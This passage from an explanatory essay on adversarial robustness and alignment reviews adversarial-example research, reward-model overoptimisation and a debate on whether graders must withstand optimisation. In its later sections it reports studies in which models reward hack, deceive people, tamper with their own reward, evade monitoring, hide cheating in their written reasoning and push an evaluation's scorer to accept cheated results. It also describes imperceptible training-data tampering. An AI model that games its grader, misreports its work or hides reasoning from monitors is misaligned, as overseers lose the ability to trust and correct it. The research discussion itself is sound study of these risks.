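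Pessimists can answer part of this objection. Bans, complaints and retraining only help after somebody has noticed a failure, which is too late if the first failure is catastrophic. Secrecy and limits on attempts are also a weak basis for a guarantee, because a capable system might find ways around them. Anyone who wants a worst-case guarantee can therefore reasonably assume a powerful attacker.

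But that defence of the toy problem shows only that researchers can't yet guarantee that a system will withstand a very strong search for errors, which is a narrower conclusion than the original reply's. Whether an AI system will fail depends on how strong a search it faces and whether it can safely decline to act when unsure. The bird-or-bicycle contest would have tested how much those conditions matter, since it let attackers choose pictures freely and let defenders abstain. A classifier that survived for 90 days would have been evidence that the standard test exaggerates the difficulty, while quick defeats would have supported the pessimists.

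## Do adversarial examples show that networks learn the wrong concepts?

Anyone who knows what a dog looks like would still recognise one after a faint change to the pixels, but a network can fail to. The network may therefore have learned something other than what a dog looks like, and a network trained on human values may likewise learn something other than those values. This argument doesn't depend on whether small pixel changes are a realistic attack.

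Zack Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a clear version of this worry. Davis fears that a network trained to recognise birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. He thinks this matters even if nobody ever attacks the network, because it means the developers don't understand what they have built. And an AI system that doesn't see the world as people do has no reason to steer it towards outcomes people value.

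One reader of the essay also complained that networks rely too heavily on fine detail, and that they answer confidently when they should be unsure because the detail matches one class and the overall shape another. Salvatore and colleagues got networks to label noise-like pictures "cat", which supports these complaints.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether attackers exploit accidents of a particular network or real regularities in the pictures. They trained an ordinary network, then chose a new class for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until the network classified it as the new class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the altered pictures looked normal but mislabeled. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested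 it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The changes were small, with an L2 size of 0.5, which is about two steps out of 255 per color value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture.

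The last row is the most striking. Suppose the fixed rule relabels every dog as a frog. The training set then contains thousands of pictures labelled "frog" that plainly show dogs, each with a faint pattern that the first network associates with frogs. A network that relied on what people see would learn to call dogs frogs, and would get every real dog wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of real pictures correctly, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in real pictures of frogs.

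Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful but non-robust features. A feature is any number computed from a picture, such as how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to go up and down with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0$$

It is non-robust if an attacker who can add a small change δ to each picture can reverse that relationship:

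$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

The many weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task fit this definition. Ordinary training favours useful features whether or not an attacker could reverse them.

A second experiment removed the non-robust features from the training pictures. For each one, the researchers started with an unrelated picture and altered it until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the training picture. The new pictures therefore contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on them without attacks had good accuracy and considerable robustness. When the researchers built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

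This account also explains why one attack often works on several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures will learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that the ones that learned most from the wrongly labelled pictures were the easiest to fool with attacks made for another network. Davis sees shared errors as evidence against the idea that gradient descent simply produces sloppy networks, because he wouldn't expect different hastily written programs to have the same bug. One reader replied that programs written in coding contests often do have the same bug.

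### Two ways to read the result

On one reading, the network did its job, because it was trained to predict labels and found patterns that predict them. Ilyas and colleagues point out that to a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. They call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people chose the notion of similarity that makes these patterns count as fragile. Davis describes this as the view that gradient descent is "too smart" rather than "too dumb".

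On the other reading, which matters more for alignment, the network did not learn what people meant. The labels marked which pictures showed frogs but did not specify which of the many signs of a frog the network should use. The same problem could arise with human values. If the people who rate a system's answers tend to prefer long ones, a network that learns to predict their ratings will do so more accurately by using length.

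*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) points out that the experiment with fixed labels implies a way to train a network to give the wrong class. Someone could make the same tiny changes to the training pictures but leave the correct labels in place. By symmetry with the original result, the network would make the planned mistake, such as calling cats birds, about 43.7% of the time. A person checking the training set would find nothing wrong. This shows that labels people consider correct don't determine which concept a network learns, but it doesn't show that ordinary data teaches such a wrong concept, because someone has to tamper with the data.

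If adversarial examples were only bugs, better training might remove them even if nobody was trying to. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, say this would be good news, but that their experiments rule out bugs as the full explanation. There is no reason to expect a better learner to drop a pattern that helps it predict. That supports Yudkowsky's doubt that more computing power alone would remove the squiggles. But it doesn't refute Christiano, who was counting on adversarial training, which does penalise fragile patterns.

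The second experiment is also evidence against the gloomiest reading, that gradient descent is bound to learn foreign concepts. Ordinary gradient descent produced a fairly robust network when the training pictures contained few fragile patterns. But the researchers needed a robust network to make those pictures, so somebody still had to specify which changes to a picture shouldn't matter, and nobody has a comparable specification for human values.

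### Some of them are bugs after all

The evidence for useful hidden patterns is weaker when the new labels are random. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also added faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a linear classifier that could use only provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 pictures. Goh compares this with 88%, but that appears to be the figure for the simplified ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, which makes the leak look more important. When the new labels followed the fixed rule, his classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. He therefore found no leak there and thought it plausible that hidden patterns explained most of the result.

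Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also make adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. His attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten separately trained networks of the same design on the correct one. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. The usual attack fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time.

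He then repeated the experiment with fixed labels and a limit of 8/255. The table shows how often the new network gave a real picture its true class and how often it gave the class the rule had assigned to pictures of that kind.

| Attack used to alter the training pictures | True class | Class assigned by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Attack that fools only one network | 2.5% | 75.9% |

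With Nakkiran's attack, the new network learned mostly from what people can see, so it called dogs frogs. Even with the usual attack, it followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite in their own experiment. Nakkiran's results with an L2 limit narrowly agree with theirs, at 33.2% for hidden patterns and 27.3% for visible content. How much a network relies on hidden patterns seems to depend on the kind of change made to the images.

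Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Its pictures are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and 10% have the wrong label. A simple classifier for this task can withstand very large changes to the pictures. A neural network was also robust after one pass through the data. But once it had memorised nearly all of its 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, changed its answer on almost every test picture. Memorising wrong labels could matter for alignment too, since people's judgements of behaviour probably contain more mistakes and disagreements than their labels for photographs.

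Engstrom and colleagues accept that both causes exist. Their claim was only that fixing the bugs won't be enough. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and treats "adversarial bugs" as blind spots in one set of weights. The distinction weakens the argument that networks learn the wrong concepts, because a blind spot that disappears when someone retrains the same network is weak evidence about what concept of a cat networks in general learn.

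Even the useful patterns may be less foreign than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them correspond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Another proposed cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and an attacker can disturb many of them at once. If that is the main cause, a network could have a fairly ordinary concept of a cat and still be just as easy to attack, because other features interfere with the way the concept is stored.

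### Shape and texture

The reader who complained about fine detail got a quick reply that this doesn't hold for large networks. The evidence comes from pictures in which shape and surface disagree, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always go by the shape. A network's shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

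*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) puts shape bias, the tendency to classify objects by shape rather than texture, at 96% for people and roughly 20–30% for most networks. The paper's own network, ViT-22B, reached 87%, the highest recorded at the time. ViT-22B is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into square patches and relates them to one another. One version also came closer to human accuracy across a wider set of tests than any earlier network.

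This is evidence against the idea that networks inevitably rely on texture where people rely on shape. But the measure of shape bias leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose one network matches the shape in 60 pictures out of 100 and the texture in 20, while another matches the shape in 30 and the texture in 5. The second has the higher shape bias, 86% against 75%, although it recognises half as many shapes. In practice, *FlexiViT* (2022) found that vision transformers with larger patches had a greater shape bias mainly because they were worse at recognising textures. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that a vision transformer had a higher shape bias than an older kind of network, but its errors were less human-like overall.

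Readers discussing Davis's essay didn't settle why ViT-22B did so well. The first reader suspected that researchers had been adjusting their designs to match people on this benchmark while also making networks larger. A second replied that people had predicted the effect of size long before anyone could test it, but conceded that networks like ViT-22B still have adversarial examples, which only look less strange to people. A network with a high shape bias relies on shape when it conflicts with another large clue, but the network can still respond to faint patterns.

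### When the attack works on people too

Davis was more impressed by an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They adversarially trained image classifiers, then attacked them with changes up to an L2 size of 30. The altered pictures also changed what people saw when they looked for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect. Two typical ImageNet pictures are about 130 apart by the same measure, so surprisingly small changes were enough to move a picture from one human category to another. That the attack found such changes would be very unlikely if the networks' categories were unrelated to ours.

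These changes are much larger than those in the usual tests, so the result doesn't show that people share the weaknesses of ordinary networks. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the picture, moves each colour value by about 20 out of 255.

Davis also points to the robust digit network by Mądry and colleagues. An attack on it with a large enough L2 limit tends to make changes that are meaningful to people, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7. He says the network appears to be "seeing the same digits we are". But an adversarially trained digit network from the same group failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background. Adversarial training seems to bring a network's concept closer to ours for the kinds of changes used in training, but not reliably for others.

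Davis tentatively concluded that better methods, perhaps with more computing power, may remove the squiggles. The reader who had raised the two complaints thought adversarial training only treats symptoms. To apply it to values, developers would have to ask people to judge many strange situations. This would be slow, and people's own values might have adversarial examples too.

### Are these errors typical?

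John David Pressman thinks pessimists give such errors too much weight when they treat them as central examples of how networks fail. His main case, in a comment under Nate Soares's essay *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, is "glitch tokens", strings of text that make a language model behave bizarrely. Developers had left these strings in the model's vocabulary but removed the data that contained them, so the model had never trained on them. He regards this as an ordinary software error that reveals little about neural networks.

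He argues that networks are sturdy in general because they learn to represent what lies between their training examples as well as the examples themselves. When researchers disable part of a network, later parts often correct the resulting error without retraining. Adding random noise to a language model's internal representation of words can even improve its performance.

This is good evidence about typical behaviour, but it doesn't rebut the argument that networks learn the wrong concepts. The digit network of 2013 was also far more robust to random noise than to changes chosen to fool it. Pressman's objection is stronger against the claim that adversarial examples show a network's whole concept of a cat to be foreign. Whether rare flaws in a mostly sound concept matter depends on whether anything searches for them.

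Image generators support Pressman's side. Davis cites Katja Grace's observation that they produce realistic human faces without forgetting the nostrils, even though nobody specified that faces have nostrils. Early writers on alignment had feared that omitting a single detail of human values could be disastrous, and networks seem good at learning details. But as another reader pointed out, a generator only has to produce another example like those it has seen, and nobody would expect bizarre errors in that task. Noise that a classifier confidently labels a cat turns up in a search for the highest-scoring input. A network could therefore learn enough about faces to generate convincing ones and still give its highest score to something that isn't a face.

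## Must a reward model withstand the system trained on it?

Training a system on a reward model is a search for outputs that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Suppose the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher. Some answers will be longer by chance and score higher, so the next batch will be a little longer on average. After enough rounds, the chatbot pads everything it writes. This can happen without anyone attacking the reward model and without the chatbot knowing that the reward model exists.

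Goodfellow compared this process with an attack on a classifier in 2017. Five years later, researchers at OpenAI measured how much damage it does.

### How far a score can be pushed

Measuring the damage directly would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the "gold" reward. They used these scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger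 than the others to imitate the way human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised system gives every answer the same probability as the starting model did, and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-n sampling it is

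$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely follows one of two formulas, depending on the method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast true quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The starting model's average score is zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

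If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward from best-of-n sampling is *d*(1 − 0.1*d*). It peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. At that point the answers are no better than the starting model's, although the small reward model scores them much higher. The table also shows a weaker reward model, with β = 0.3. Both values of β are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.3 |
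|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 0.83 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 (peak) | −2.50 |
| about 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 | −20 |

Because *d* grows so slowly with *n*, nobody using the better reward model would sample enough answers to reach the peak. With the weaker one, taking the best of 1,000 answers gives a worse result than taking the best of 43.

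Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, because each step starts from the model the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Under the second formula, the true reward peaks at about 37% of the distance at which the gain has completely disappeared. The two methods' distances aren't comparable, though, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement.

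The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it held. Some of their other results are reassuring. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which the researchers interpret as a smooth improvement in robustness. More training comparisons also helped, once there were at least about 2,000. A language model with 6 billion weights exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion did, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

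Random error in the scores explains only part of the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. The highest-scoring answer then owes part of its score to a lucky error, and on average only half of the apparent gain is real. True quality still rises with the score, so errors of this kind can't make the answers worse. Gao and colleagues expect the decline in true reward to come mainly from errors on answers unlike those the reward model trained on. Such errors are the reward model's counterpart of adversarial examples. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

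Because the gold model is correct by definition, the experiment also leaves out the problem that people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. The language models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

### Proposals that depend on a helper

In FAR AI's March 2023 essay, Adam Gleave and Euan McLean extended this concern beyond reward models. Most plans for aligning a powerful system use other AI systems to train or check it. If all current networks are exploitable, so are these helper systems, and the main system may learn to exploit them. Gleave and McLean are less concerned about outsiders attacking the main system, because an aligned system isn't necessarily dangerous if somebody can trick it, while a system that has learned to fool the helper training it may not be aligned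 at all.

The table gives the essay's subjective ratings.

| Approach | How it works | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, as in RLHF | A reward model scores the main system's outputs | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AI systems | AI systems help people judge work they couldn't check alone | Medium | High | High |
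| Imitation learning | The system copies human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | A model that copies people tackles harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Tests or inspection look for faults in the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The first two approaches have the highest risk because the main system is trained to get a better verdict from the helper. A system that imitates people gains nothing from an inflated score, but its ability stops at about the human level. In imitative amplification, a model has an incentive to avoid asking its copies questions that would confuse them. However, it shares all their weaknesses, so if one copy goes wrong, the error could spread through the rest of the answer. Auditing tools are safer as long as they don't supply a training signal, but developers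 still introduce some optimization pressure when they use the results to decide whether to abandon a run or change its settings.

Gleave and McLean also point out that some flaws in a reward model are harmless. They imagine a self-driving car that earns 1 point for reaching its destination, 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs, and −10 for crashing. Somebody with the right stickers can waste the passenger's time, but crashing still loses the car points. It might be enough to rule out the disastrous errors, as with Christiano's malign failures. Gleave and McLean doubted that researchers would solve robustness in time, so they preferred to look for alignment methods that still work when the helpers are vulnerable.

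### Is the cost only more feedback?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that ordinary RLHF is already such a method, provided that developers keep collecting human feedback during training. If the chatbot starts giving a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, people will soon see those answers and mark them down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. It only has to be right, most of the time, about the answers the chatbot currently gives, until the next round of feedback. On this view, a fragile reward model needs more human judgements but isn't dangerous. The people giving feedback must still be hard to fool, which Greenblatt considered a different problem.

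Gleave agreed up to a point but thought the number of human judgements needed could become enormous. Suppose an overrated answer can use any combination of 20 tricks. If one correction stops a trick from raising the score in any answer, 20 corrections are enough. If people have to correct every combination separately, they need about a million. He argued that developers who needed that many judgements might as well drop the reward model and train directly on human scores. He also pointed out that networks had remained vulnerable after deliberate adversarial training, and he saw no reason to expect the accidental kind in RLHF to do better.

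Greenblatt replied that, in practice, companies were using RLHF widely, the amount of feedback it needed didn't seem to be a serious obstacle, and more powerful models appeared to need less. He also pointed to a new method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. He thought DPO should remove the concern about standard RLHF entirely. Gleave suspected that it would only hide the problem inside the chatbot, and he suggested testing this the way Gao and colleagues had tested reward models.

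A year later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) did so for DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, including the eventual decline. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. So Gleave was right to suspect that dropping the separate reward model doesn't stop a system from over-optimising a fixed set of human choices.

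But Greenblatt's main argument was about fresh feedback, and here Gao and colleagues had already worked out a prediction. Suppose developers divide a training run of total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

If every round stops at its own peak, *k* rounds give *k* times the gain of one, which would make the extra feedback well worth collecting. But the researchers warned that the formula must fail once the rounds are short enough, and that nobody had checked its assumptions.

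*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated feedback in a simulation with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round as the trained reward models came closer to the gold one, but the gains began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained. The feedback worked as Greenblatt had described, but without the steady gains that the formula predicts.

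The number of judgements matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain from *M* comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

*K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow, σ is how much the true quality of answers varies, and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. When data is the limiting factor, the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *M*, the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain requires raising *M* to about the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The formula also implies that developers risk over-optimising if they let *K* grow faster than the logarithm of *M*.

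Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth in peak reward using a gold model with 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, and the logarithm alone explained 99.0%. The exact shape of the curve is therefore less certain than the steeply diminishing returns.

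These returns seem to imply a number of corrections closer to Gleave's million than to his 20. But the mathematical model assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of any other, so a correction can't carry over to similar answers. The experiment used real networks, which can generalise, but it collected all its comparisons from the starting model before any optimisation. Greenblatt's argument depends on collecting them later, from the answers the chatbot gives after optimisation has changed it. Even if the limit on the gain were very low, the only consequence would be that the chatbot improves less than its developers hoped.

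### What a rewarded mistake might teach

Greenblatt made the same point about danger in the original exchange. He expected a system that fools its reward model only to do its job somewhat worse, a failure he considered benign in Christiano's terms. He also expected the problem to show up early, because exploiting a reward model doesn't take much intelligence, and he thought companies would have commercial reasons to fix it.

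Gleave thought the systems being trained could become malign. In his view, training can safely turn a harmless starting model into a more capable one as long as it rewards only good behaviour. If training rewards bad behaviour even for a while, it may strengthen some part of the system that works against people's interests. Developers might later notice and penalise that behaviour, but he wasn't sure whether the penalty would remove the harmful part or make it harder to detect.

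He thought this was most likely when developers want a system to do much better than people. Human examples can't teach such abilities, so the system needs far more reinforcement learning, and people may not be able to give fresh feedback fast enough. Greenblatt agreed that training for long without fresh feedback would probably be hopeless, but he thought developers could easily avoid doing that.

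Gleave suggested that developers train the system on the current reward model, have people judge the result, and use their judgements to improve the reward model. They would then return the system to its earlier state and retrain it, repeating the process until people approved of the result. This way, the final system would keep nothing it had learned from a bad reward. He expected the method to need much more feedback than ordinary RLHF, and suggested using the difference to measure the burden of poor robustness. The 2025 simulation of repeated feedback gives the idea some support. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust option tested, though it left less room for optimisation.

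*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, summarises evidence that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025. When a model learned to reward hack, meaning to score well in a way its developers didn't intend, it also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Anthropic then applied RLHF, which removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. This is close to what Gleave feared, because the correction made the system look better where people were checking and left the problem elsewhere.

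Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic followed this up on a larger scale in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. The original model never carried out such attacks. But the trained model seemed aligned when a test had no clear grader or when misbehaving wouldn't earn a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn reward beyond the task at hand.

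These results count against Greenblatt's expectation that fooling the grader would only make a system less useful, but they don't show that training produced a system opposed to people in general. The model seems to have aimed for a high score, even if getting it required doing harm. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues against building systems that aim at a grader's score. The researchers also deliberately used many exploitable tasks, so the results are weak evidence of what a brief mistake would do.

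Greenblatt later helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigate a real incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had spent days trying to get an evaluation's scorer to accept cheated results.

Anthropic's most successful remedy in the 2025 study was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. A model that cheats under those instructions is still following them, and the misbehaviour spreads less. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works and that the protection has gaps. But the remedy limits the harm without making the grader harder to fool, which is the kind of method FAR AI had hoped for.

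### Written tests and learned judges

Most of the cheating that Rogero describes exploits automated tests, answer keys or the software around them, rather than a learned model's judgement. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists and tests it on five of them. A program that just stores the five correct answers will pass. The test worked as written, but the developer had specified too little of what the program should do. A reward model that overrates padded answers makes a different kind of error. It was supposed to predict human judgements, and the people who trained it would mark those answers down.

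A perfectly robust reward model would prevent a chatbot from learning to pad its answers, but it would not prevent a system from cheating on written tests. Such cheating is therefore poor evidence that learned models are fragile. It is better evidence for another premise of the argument about the optimiser, that training finds and strengthens whatever scores well. Systems that exploit tests often plan to do so, whereas a chatbot can drift into padding its answers without a plan. In a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman that Rogero cites, 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's written reasoning.

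OpenAI had a clear case of the learned kind in 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins far too often. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Training strengthened the habit, and the resulting answers then became training data for new models. This unintended error spread through several models, but it was the sort of harmless failure that Greenblatt expected.

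Another of Rogero's examples is more worrying because the helper's job was to catch misbehaviour. Many AI systems reason in writing before they act, and developers often use a second system to read that reasoning and flag cheating. When developers make the second system's verdict part of the training reward, the first can learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating. FAR AI had rated auditing tools a fairly low risk, partly because developers don't normally train on their verdicts.

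## Must an AI's own values withstand every input?

A reward model has to cope with a system that training pushes towards high scores. After training, the system acts on whatever values it has acquired, and perhaps nothing is left to search for flaws in them. Several researchers therefore deny that an aligned system needs adversarial robustness at all. An image classifier fails because an attacker looks for its mistakes, but a system that shares its developers' goals has no reason to look for its own mistakes.

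### A bridge that looks for its own weak points

In 2019 Rohin Shah, then at UC Berkeley, argued that people build useful things by understanding the parts and deliberately putting them together. He concluded that a better understanding of AI should help on balance, even if it also brings powerful systems sooner. Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, replied in an essay that a useful system isn't necessarily a secure one. He imagined a bridge that, if its builders made a small mistake, would search for its own weak points, hide them, and bring itself down when it had the chance.

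Pace took his reason for expecting this from Christiano. Training tries a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for itself would also score well, because pleasing the trainers is a good way to get influence. Partly understanding such a system would not necessarily help. It could make the understood part more useful while the system continued to pursue influence through the parts no one understood.

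Shah agreed that people facing a powerful adversary need security, but he found it odd to plan on building one. He thought developers should make systems that try to do what people want and, if they can't, should limit the systems' power or not build them. Securing a hostile system far more capable than its makers should be the last resort. He still wanted very low failure rates, because a chance failure could create an adversary, but this is a weaker requirement than withstanding a deliberate search for failures. If a training method produced a hostile system once in a million runs, developers would have nothing to defend against in the other 999,999. Shah's optimism depended on AI improving gradually, and he said a sudden jump would radically change his views.

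A defender of MIRI's position answered that a system can reach a dangerous outcome without being hostile, because it searches a huge number of possibilities and the highest-scoring ones are often extreme cases its developers never pictured. Shah hoped that early, survivable failures would reveal many of these cases. He also expected useful systems to have enough common sense, and enough uncertainty about their goals, to avoid extremes. By this point the debate was more about how an AI system searches for plans than about enemies.

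### The optimizer's curse

Alex Turner took up that question in a series of essays in late 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. A grader is any procedure, learned or written, that scores a system's plans or outputs. Turner agreed with the pessimists about robustness, because he was fairly sure nobody will find a grader that withstands a determined search for its errors. But he thought only some designs need one.

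His argument starts from the optimizer's curse. Anyone who compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate tends to pick one they have overestimated. The second column of the table shows the average overestimate when all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The third column instead assumes that one plan in a billion makes the grader return an absurdly high score.

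| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | Chance of meeting the one-in-a-billion flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 3 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 6.4 | 99.995% |

Ordinary errors grow slowly as the search widens. The rare flaw hardly matters when someone compares three plans, but it almost certainly decides the choice among ten billion, because its absurd score beats all the others. The table also assumes that the plans are a random sample. A system that understood its grader could find the flaw directly, as an attacker with gradients does.

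The people who first described the curse proposed distrusting very high estimates, given how good such options usually are. Turner points out that this requires accurate expectations, and that a wide enough search will find the places where those expectations are wrong. He doesn't think the curse does much harm in everyday life. If he is grumpy while considering the second of three research projects, he may pass it over even if it is the best, but that mistake won't be fatal.

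### Two children

Turner illustrates the danger with two imaginary schoolboys. One boy's mother makes him want to do whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, so he chooses the plan that scores highest in his mental model of her. The other boy's mother makes him want to work hard and behave well.

At first the boys act alike. But the first boy's mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and his model of her rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym. As he gets smarter, he finds bigger errors in the model. Eventually he discovers that drawing certain meaningless symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a particular angle earns a rating of ten million, where a good plan used to get eight or nine. The second boy has no reason to draw the symbols, because drawing them isn't hard work.

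Turner objects to any system whose main or only aim is a high score from a grader, including one that tries to maximise people's approval. He also objects to a system that scores every possible plan with a fixed formula and picks the highest-scoring one. He does not object to a person who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds the most fun, since that person wants the fun and not the rating. His argument does not cover the use of graders in training, because it concerns the aims of the trained system.

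Turner noted that simple goals don't seem to make the problem any easier. He thought a superintelligent system that searched all real-world plans for the one with the highest grade would exploit the grader even if its task was to plant flowers or play noughts and crosses. He therefore attributed the problem to the design, not to the complexity of human values.

One suggested fix is to make the grader more intelligent as the system does, since checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner replied that checking stops being easier when the planner knows how the grader works and builds the plan to fool it. He suspected that a grader as intelligent as a person could not withstand an equally intelligent planner.

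### Values that steer the search

Turner instead treats values as a large collection of small influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person's liking for sweets might consist of thousands of them. Someone who lost one, such as salivating at the word "candy" when hungry, would still like sweets. On this account, a person has no internal formula that a search could maximise.

These influences also affect what a person or an AI system thinks about next. A system that wants diamonds can predict that looking for ways to fool itself will produce no diamonds, so it thinks about better manufacturing methods instead. Turner compares this with a kind man who becomes violent whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he stays away from the house and tries to change. He doesn't have to be safe everywhere, as long as he understands the danger and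 doesn't start out inside the house.

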